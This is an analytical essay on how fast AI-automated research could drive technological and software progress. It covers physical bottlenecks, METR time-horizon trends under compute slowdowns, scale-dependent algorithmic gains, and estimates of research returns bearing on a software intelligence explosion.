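Everything so far assumes that technological progress depends only on thinking. Researchers also need laboratories, instruments, pilot plants and people to run them, and some experiments take years no matter how clever their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these constraints will slow progress, so they raise the required increase in research effort over the decade from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

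An increase of 10,000-fold in ten years requires 2.5-fold growth a year. If growth starts at 25-fold a year, the log growth rate could fall by a factor of about 3.5, or the percentage growth rate by a factor of 16, before progress missed that target. The allowance therefore uses surprisingly little of the margin. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the 10,000-fold requirement with a ten-billion-fold increase, which they attribute to their conservative scenario. Their table for that scenario lists only a ten-million-fold increase, which is still a thousand times the requirement.

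The tenfold allowance comes from a version of the equation in which research effort combines thinking with physical inputs. Wages make up about 70% of US research spending, so MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to grow enough to make up for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse again assume a jump at the start. With steady growth instead, thinking would have to grow about 3.1-fold a year, or roughly 80,000-fold over the decade, and the log growth rate could fall only by a factor of 2.8. Their conservative scenario still passes the century mark, with about 170 years' worth of progress.

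Frozen laboratories are a pessimistic assumption, but the equation is optimistic in another way. It lets thinking replace equipment without limit, so a single laboratory could support any rate of progress given enough thinking. Many economists think research and production have "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole process however well the others go. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up a lot only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

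*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) presents a model of the US economy, fitted to data on past automation, in which both goods and ideas depend on weak links. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Neither forecast directly contradicts MacAskill and Moorhouse, who ask what happens once AI can do almost all the thinking in research. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI takes over tasks gradually, and most of the delay comes from waiting for the last ones.

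The progress implied by MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation depends heavily on how readily thinking can replace physical inputs, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Their equation implies an elasticity of 1, at which more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. Below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research. If the elasticity were 0.5 and physical inputs stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only 3.3-fold, and the decade would produce roughly 18 years of progress. Reaching a century of progress with fixed physical inputs would require an elasticity above about 0.82, even with unlimited thinking from the first day.

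Nobody knows the elasticity for research. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for labour and capital, but it describes production in general, where "labour" includes manual work. If the figure for research is similar, physical research capacity would limit progress more than the growth of AI effort would. With an elasticity of 0.5, a century of progress in a decade would require physical research capacity to grow about 90% a year, even if AI effort were unlimited.

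Waiting is a separate problem, since a second laboratory doesn't make a five-year drug trial finish sooner. In a footnote that credits the economist Phil Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount, about half of today's pace. The idea is that researchers first do the work they can split up, and more and more of what remains has to happen in sequence.

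MacAskill and Moorhouse find that a ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than their figure suggests, because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. It averages about seven times today's speed over the ten years, so their conservative scenario yields 70 years of progress instead of a century. Even 25-fold growth yields only about 130 years. These results also exclude fishing out. With β back at 2.4, 25-fold growth for a full decade yields only about 50 years of progress, which is short of a century even without any slowdown.

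| Assumption about research | Yearly growth in AI effort needed for a century in a decade | Tolerable cut in the log growth rate of 25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 1.4-fold | 8.9 times |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation | 2.2-fold | 4.1 times |
| Their extra tenfold allowance | 2.5-fold | 3.5 times |
| Physical inputs frozen, thinking can replace them | 3.1-fold | 2.8 times |
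| Logarithmic returns, no fishing out | 11-fold | 1.3 times |
| Logarithmic returns with fishing out | far above 25-fold | none |
| Physical inputs frozen, elasticity of 0.5 | no rate is enough | none |

The assumptions about experiments matter far more than the exact growth rate of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think the lower rows are too pessimistic.

Overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't set the pace. Medicine and particle physics could stand still while mathematics, computer science and computational biology sped up. But if the fast fields account for a quarter of technological progress and the rest doesn't speed up, they need to move 37 times as fast for overall progress to be ten times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates that thinking and routine mathematical work account for perhaps 90% of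 the bottleneck in pure mathematics. Removing that 90% would make mathematics about ten times as fast, well short of 37, and most sciences depend more on experiments. Duraisamy notes that the proportions could shift as AI improves, which could make the speed-up larger.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another weakness of the average in a footnote. When productivity in an industry rises very quickly, its products get cheaper. Unless people buy much more of them, the industry shrinks as a share of the economy, and its progress counts for less in the total.

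The reply about equipment is more persuasive. If laboratory time is scarce and thinking is nearly free, it makes sense to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI researchers could also reanalyse existing data, and simulations could replace some experiments in fields such as materials science and pharmacokinetics, the study of how drugs move through the body. Most research today limits the time spent thinking because researchers are expensive, so the past may be a poor guide to how much more thinking could achieve with a fixed amount of equipment.

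GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, provides some evidence of what happens when AI makes one step of research much easier. According to Benjamin Jones's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), it suggested about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Jones regards this as real creativity, but also as the beginning of the research process, because somebody still has to find out whether a material is useful. AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the whole process. GNoME did one task extremely well. The AI researchers that MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind would also plan the tests and interpret the results, though people or machines would still have to make the materials.

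MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to have advantages that human researchers lack. Developers can train AI specifically for science, whereas human brains didn't evolve for it. A single AI could master many fields at once, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. These advantages would improve the quality of thinking, not just the number of researchers. That helps if thinking is what limits progress, but it helps less with an experiment that takes five years to run.

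Finally, they argue that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. Scarce laboratories would attract investment, and AI systems could direct human workers to run more experiments until robots could take over from them. They expect robots and automated factories eventually to build more of themselves, with industrial output doubling every few years or even every few months. Doubling every few months would far exceed the 90% annual growth in physical capacity that an elasticity of 0.5 requires, but doubling every three years is growth of only 26% a year. The expansion would also start gradually, because humans would have to help build the first sophisticated robots, so part of the decade after parity might pass before laboratories multiplied at close to the necessary rate.

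We also can't infer much about particular inventions from a century of average progress. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become and hardly at all about how difficult specific technologies would be to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and what equipment they control, and estimating how long they would take to develop it. It identifies only one public example, a study by Damon Binder of solar power built by abundant robot labour, which found that a minimal system could double within weeks.

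## How slower growth in compute would slow the rest

A chip shortage could slow algorithmic progress as well as training, because companies also need chips for experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of AI's abilities.

### From compute to time horizons

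Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure AI's abilities by its time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times specialists in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity on a set of tasks. It then gives AI models the same tasks and works out how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long specialists take, at which the model should succeed half the time.

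GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This means it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human testers also start each task with little background, so they work more like new employees than people who know the project.

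The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and compute grew exponentially over the same period. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker connect the two trends with a pair of equations. The first makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation has the same form as MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for technology, but compute for experiments, E, takes the place of research effort:

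growth rate of A = a × E^λ × A^(−β)

If E grows steadily, the gains from more experiments and the losses from fishing out come into balance when

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

At recent growth rates, half of any departure from this balance disappears within months. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the equations combine to give

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

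Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, and all growth rates are logarithmic. Because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker infer that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, cutting g by any factor cuts the time horizon's growth rate by the same factor.

They estimate that γ is about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, if compute quadruples in a year, algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.7-fold and effective compute about 15-fold. The time horizon then grows 3.4-fold, doubling about every seven months, as it has in the past. If compute only doubles each year, the time horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

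### Testing the link

Two steady trends are weak evidence that one causes the other, since many things grew steadily in those years, including the number of AI researchers. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore looked at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share algorithms, so differences in compute should explain most of the differences in time horizon. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

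The analysis used 30 data points and gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. A single slope between compute and time horizon, both on log scales, explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size fell as the models grew. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

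The fit is good, but it supports only the first equation. The algorithms don't change within a family, so the test can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, the more controversial half of the model. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker don't regard the evidence as decisive. From the same data, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about twofold to 37-fold.

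The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. The projections imply that OpenAI's compute would grow at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If compute kept to its past trend, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown would delay the one-month horizon by seven years.

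Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they need comes after growth in compute has slowed. The delays also get longer if γ falls as models get bigger, and the flattening at the top of the data may be a sign that it does. In a version of the forecast that allows for this, a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

### Adding researchers

Because the second equation leaves out labour, the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. In the model, a company with a million AI researchers would improve its algorithms no faster than a company with ten if both had the same chips.

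In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker replace E with a mixture of experimental compute and human labour, giving labour a weight of about two thirds. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon grows about 45% more slowly instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute still affects training directly and was growing much faster than the staff. If investors cut back on both chips and hiring, the slowdown is the full 50% again.

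Labour matters more when the slowdown is severe. If compute stopped growing, growth in the time horizon would fall towards zero in the original model. With labour included, the same estimates imply that the horizon would keep doubling about every five years as long as the number of human researchers grew 1.6-fold a year. AI researchers would multiply much faster as software improved, so they might sustain progress without new chips.

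### The time horizon has sped up

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than they did from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR had already warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

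A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. The next table shows how long those doublings would take if the log growth rate fell.

| Growth rate of the time horizon | Doubling time | Time from 27 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate | 3.6 months | 9 months |
| A half | 7.2 months | 19 months |
| A quarter | 14 months | 3.2 years |
| A tenth | 3 years | 7.9 years |
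| A hundredth | 30 years | 79 years |

If progress slowed by half, it would still match the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. Models would then reach a one-month horizon in mid-2028, earlier than the date forecast in 2025 without a slowdown. At a hundredth of the current rate, they would reach it in about 2105.

The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. But if METR's timings were off by as much as its testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would put the one-month horizon between five and 14 months away. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether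 stronger testers had taken on the harder tasks. If they had, that might affect the doubling time as well.

Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated earlier progress, but it can't explain the speed-up since March 2025, because the best models' horizons were already past 30 minutes by then.

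METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Forecasters have inferred horizons at 80% reliability from general capability scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these horizons with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google, and found that they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would delay each milestone by about 18 months at METR's current pace, or by 15 years at a tenth of that pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that progress on real work is slower than METR's doubling time suggests.

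The compute-only model doesn't fit the faster trend well. The log growth rate of the time horizon has roughly doubled, so the log growth rate of compute should have doubled too. A company whose compute had been growing fourfold a year would now need sixteenfold growth, and Epoch AI's figures for chips and training runs show nothing close to that.

One possible explanation is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of total compute, so companies could expand it much faster than they could buy chips. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

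Another explanation is that AI is already doing some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If so, labour matters more than the compute-only model assumes, and a chip shortage would slow progress less than that model predicts. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

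### Algorithms that work best at scale

Algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the models companies train. Some algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so their benefit grows as companies train larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found this while trying to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

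They started with a small transformer, swapped its modern components for older ones one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to transformers from LSTMs (an older type of neural network), suggested a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining the changes produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

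Scale explained most of the rest. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data multiplied the gain by another 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a log scale.

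An old invention can therefore look like continuing progress. Suppose a company trains a bigger transformer every year and always uses "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The algorithmic efficiency of its models grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, and stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The 63% growth requires no new inventions, but the company has to keep buying more compute.

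If compute had stopped growing, developers would have lost only part of the 88%. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute levels. Developers would have kept that advantage but missed the later increase. They might also have missed some inventions entirely, because an algorithm that helps only large models can look useless in a small experiment.

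The estimates involve a lot of extrapolation because the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale, although the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way. They didn't run experiments on better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

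Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress depended on scale but ask what would have happened without it. Researchers expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that suited large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Bigger training runs can't explain this gain, because the runs needed to reach the same target got smaller. But researchers may still have needed more and more compute for the experiments that found the improvements.

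*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders. It treats scale dependence as a change in how steeply performance rises with compute, and its results stay the same with that change. But those results concern the long-run gap between developers, not how fast the leaders would progress if their compute stopped growing.

### Will growth in compute slow down?

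Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, while the performance that a dollar buys has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly match the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, and spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth on a log scale.

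Physical limits probably won't stop this growth before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes, and expects enough supply for runs of about 10 gigawatts. New chip factories take three to five years to build, and shortages sometimes delay important components. Even so, according to the report, developers could train a model by 2030 with 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, or about fivefold growth a year from 2023. This growth depends on continued investment.

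Recent deliveries don't suggest that chip production has reached a limit. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Individual data centres are growing more slowly than training runs have. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless another site overtakes it first, the capacity of the largest data centre will grow only a little over twofold a year. Developers could make up some of the difference by spreading a training run across several sites.

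Developers can't keep making training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that the duration of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, training runs will reach nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

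Bigger projects also take longer. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once when returns are uncertain. They will pay for one expansion, see how much the resulting products earn, and then decide on the next. If each round multiplies compute tenfold, lengthening the round from one year to two cuts growth from tenfold to 3.2-fold a year.

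The leading companies are still increasing their spending on compute quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Within a few years, frontier labs could run out of room to expand by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

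To keep quadrupling compute after that, they would need the world's supply of chips to grow faster, which would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI expected annual investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and to use up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies. If chips keep getting 49% better per dollar each year, fourfold growth in compute requires spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks growth this fast would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis of frontier training systems, also forecasts that compute growth will slow towards the end of the decade.

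If spending levelled off instead, compute would keep growing, because each year's money would buy better chips. With chips improving 49% a year, the world's total compute would eventually grow at the same rate. Its log growth rate would then be about a third of the rate when compute grows three- to fourfold a year. If everything else slowed in proportion, as the compute-only model predicts, the step from 27 hours to a working month would take between two and three years instead of nine months. This is a large slowdown, but under MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation, even a roughly fourfold cut would still allow a century of progress in a decade.

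If growth in compute slowed a hundredfold, compute would grow only 1% or 2% a year. For that to happen, chips would have to almost stop improving, and companies would have to buy few chips beyond those needed to replace old ones.

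## When AI improves AI: slower progress and lower returns

The calculations so far take the growth of research effort as given. But once AI systems do the research, better software also means more researchers to improve it further. This loop speeds up if the returns to research, r, are above 1 and fades if they are below 1. Slower progress doesn't change r, so a loop with r above 1 would still accelerate if everything happened a hundred times more slowly, though over centuries instead of years. A fall in r could stop the acceleration, and some central estimates are close enough to 1 that a fall of a fifth would be enough.

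### Why r has to be above 1

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an example. A company has a fixed number of chips, which can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the first doubling takes two months. The chips can then run two researchers. But discoveries get harder, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers finish in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows.

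If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. By this arithmetic, infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months.

The border between the two cases is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last. The workforce then just keeps up, and each doubling takes two months. At this border, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, equals 1. It is about 0.63 in the first example and about 1.7 in the second.

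The same condition follows from the idea production function that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology as a whole. Let A now stand for software efficiency:

growth rate of A = a × S^λ × A^(−β)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the research effort S. Putting A in place of S, and letting a absorb the constants, gives

growth rate of A = a × A^(λ − β)

As software improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r is λ ÷ β, growth accelerates only if r is above 1. This assumes that AI does all the research. While humans still do part of it, doubling the efficiency of AI less than doubles total research effort, so the feedback loop is weaker.

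### Two ways to slow the loop

If the constant a falls to a hundredth of its value, software improves a hundred times more slowly at every level of efficiency. The loop goes through the same stages but takes a hundred times as long over each. Whether the next doubling takes more or less time than the last depends only on λ and β, which haven't changed.

For example, suppose software efficiency is growing threefold a year when AI takes over the research. Let r be 1.2 and λ be 1, which makes β about 0.83. After t years,

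A = (1 − t ÷ T)^(−6), where T = 6 ÷ ln 3, or about 5.5 years

A goes to infinity as t approaches 5.5 years. The table shows how this changes if progress slows or if r falls because discoveries get harder more quickly (a higher β).

| | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain | Time until the formula diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 | 3.7 years | 4.9 years | 5.5 years |
| r = 1.2, ten times slower | 37 years | 49 years | 55 years |
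| r = 1.2, a hundred times slower | 373 years | 491 years | 546 years |
| r = 1 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | never |
| r = 0.96 (cut by a fifth) | 7.3 years | 17 years | never |
| r = 0.6 (cut by half) | 135 years | about 13,700 years | never |

Acceleration therefore sustains itself however much the process slows, but not if r falls by more than a sixth. Over the next few decades, though, a fast loop that falls just short of sustaining its acceleration matters far more than a very slow one that does sustain it. With r at 0.96, software still improves a thousandfold in about seven years, some fifty times sooner than in an explosion running at a hundredth of the speed. If r falls to 0.6, however, each doubling takes 59% longer than the last, and a thousandfold gain takes more than a century.

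A lower λ delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. If crowding is severe enough to lower λ to 0.3, and r is still 1.2, the formula diverges after 18 years instead of 5.5.

If AI progress slows, we will need to know what happened to research effort to tell whether returns to research have fallen. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that when software and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. In their data on computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of researchers about every 13 months, so r comes to 1.45. If both had grown half as fast, doubling every 18 and 26 months, r would be the same. But if efficiency had doubled every 18 months while the number of researchers still doubled every 13, r would be only 0.72.

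The claim about a hundredfold slowdown is ambiguous in the same way. If growth in research effort and algorithmic progress slowed together by the same factor, r would not change. If algorithmic progress slowed a hundredfold while companies kept adding researchers at the present rate, r would also fall a hundredfold, which would rule out a software explosion.

### What it means for a formula to diverge

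A model that predicts infinitely efficient software in five and a half years can be wrong about that and still be a good guide to the years before then. Ord compares such results to singularities in physics, which often mark where a model stops applying. An accelerating curve may fit a large range of capabilities even if it fits only a short stretch of time.

In the example above, the formula becomes unrealistic well before the final date. After a millionfold gain, the next doubling takes about three weeks, and after a trillionfold gain it takes about two days. Companies have to train and test each new system, so each round of improvement will probably have a minimum length. Once rounds reach that minimum, if each still multiplies capability by the same factor, the growth rate stops rising and capability grows exponentially, though still very fast. Later, capability levels off as the remaining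 improvements run out.

A measure of AI progress can go to infinity without producing a superintelligence. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system reaches 100% reliability. Similarly, an AI with unlimited effective compute might still do badly at tasks whose answers nobody can score reliably, because much recent training depends on such scores.

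Progress can still be fast when the formula doesn't diverge. Ord argues that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers of an explosion, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### Estimates of r

Erdil and his co-authors estimated r for five kinds of software and, for comparison, the productivity of the US economy. The table gives their central estimates. The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except in the last two rows, which have standard errors instead.

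| Field | Period | Growth in efficiency | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a logical formula can be true | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
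| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| US productivity | 1948–2014 | 1.4% a year | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |

Estimated returns to research are much higher for software than for the economy as a whole, and four of the five central estimates for software are above 1. But only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has a weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred that SAT solver performance doubles every two years from another study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance.

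For the first four fields, only one figure was available for progress over the whole period, so the estimates combine it with broad assumptions about what r might be. They measure research effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject, which depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. The number of people working on a new topic can grow very fast from a tiny base, which makes r look low, while a count that includes neighbouring fields grows more slowly and makes r look high. Neither count includes the growth in compute for experiments, which may have produced part of the progress.

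Chess has the best data of the five, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency and a daily count of the tests that its developers ran. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 2.4, but the full statistical model gives 0.83. The simple method fails here because it attributes all the progress to the growth in testing, when even a constant amount of testing would have improved the program for years. The full model gives good evidence that testing affected progress, but it can't rule out that progress also affected testing, with people testing more when the program looked promising.

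The evidence is weaker for the US economy than for chess. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so steadily that Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Bloom and colleagues derived their high value of β for the whole economy from the same data, so the calculation of how much effort a century of progress would take is also less reliable.

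Eth and Davidson raise the estimate for computer vision because it measures only reductions in the compute needed for training. Other improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools, multiply the effect of those reductions, and software progress also makes AI more capable. They think each of these could double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower that range to between 0.5 and 2, whose midpoint on a log scale is 1, because past researchers had more hardware every year and an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips would not.

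*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a similar default of 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, but argues that the measures of research input and output behind these estimates are very imperfect.

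Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether growth will eventually run away, because that depends on how the returns change afterward. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but knowing how fast r is falling would be at least as useful.

### A simulation in which the returns run out

Forethought's simulation of a software explosion, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, does let r fall. It begins when AI can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour 900-fold. The simulation assumes that compute stays fixed from then on and that no human slows the process to check for safety or understand what is happening.

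The first question is how much faster software progress becomes on the day of automation. Davidson and Houlden collect several estimates for AI of roughly this ability, ranging from fivefold to 28-fold. These come from surveys of AI researchers, a breakdown of the ways extra labour could help, and a simple economic model. The simulation uses lower figures, between twofold and 32-fold with a median of eight, because earlier, weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

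They reach their median for r through a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new scale of hardware to invent algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits before full automation | 1.2 |

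The result is sensitive to the second step's estimate of how much more useful it is to double training efficiency than to double the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments but used a factor of 2. With 1.7, the final estimate is about 1.0, right at the threshold, and with 2.5 it is about 1.5.

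They also estimate r for running costs alone, leaving out gains in ability, and get between 1 and 2. But this estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore seems to depend on AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous.

Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty by drawing r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that progress accelerates after automation. Lowering every value of r by a fifth would reduce the chance to 48%, and halving every value would reduce it to 27%. Slowing progress by any constant factor would leave the chance at 58%.

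### How much room software has to improve

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles, and reaches zero when software can't get any better. The distance to that limit therefore determines how long any acceleration lasts. Davidson and Houlden put this distance at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient.

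One estimate of how much more efficient AI training could become comes from comparing AI with the human brain. A person's brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession. If the first AI that can automate research takes 10^28 operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimate ranges from 100-fold to a millionfold.

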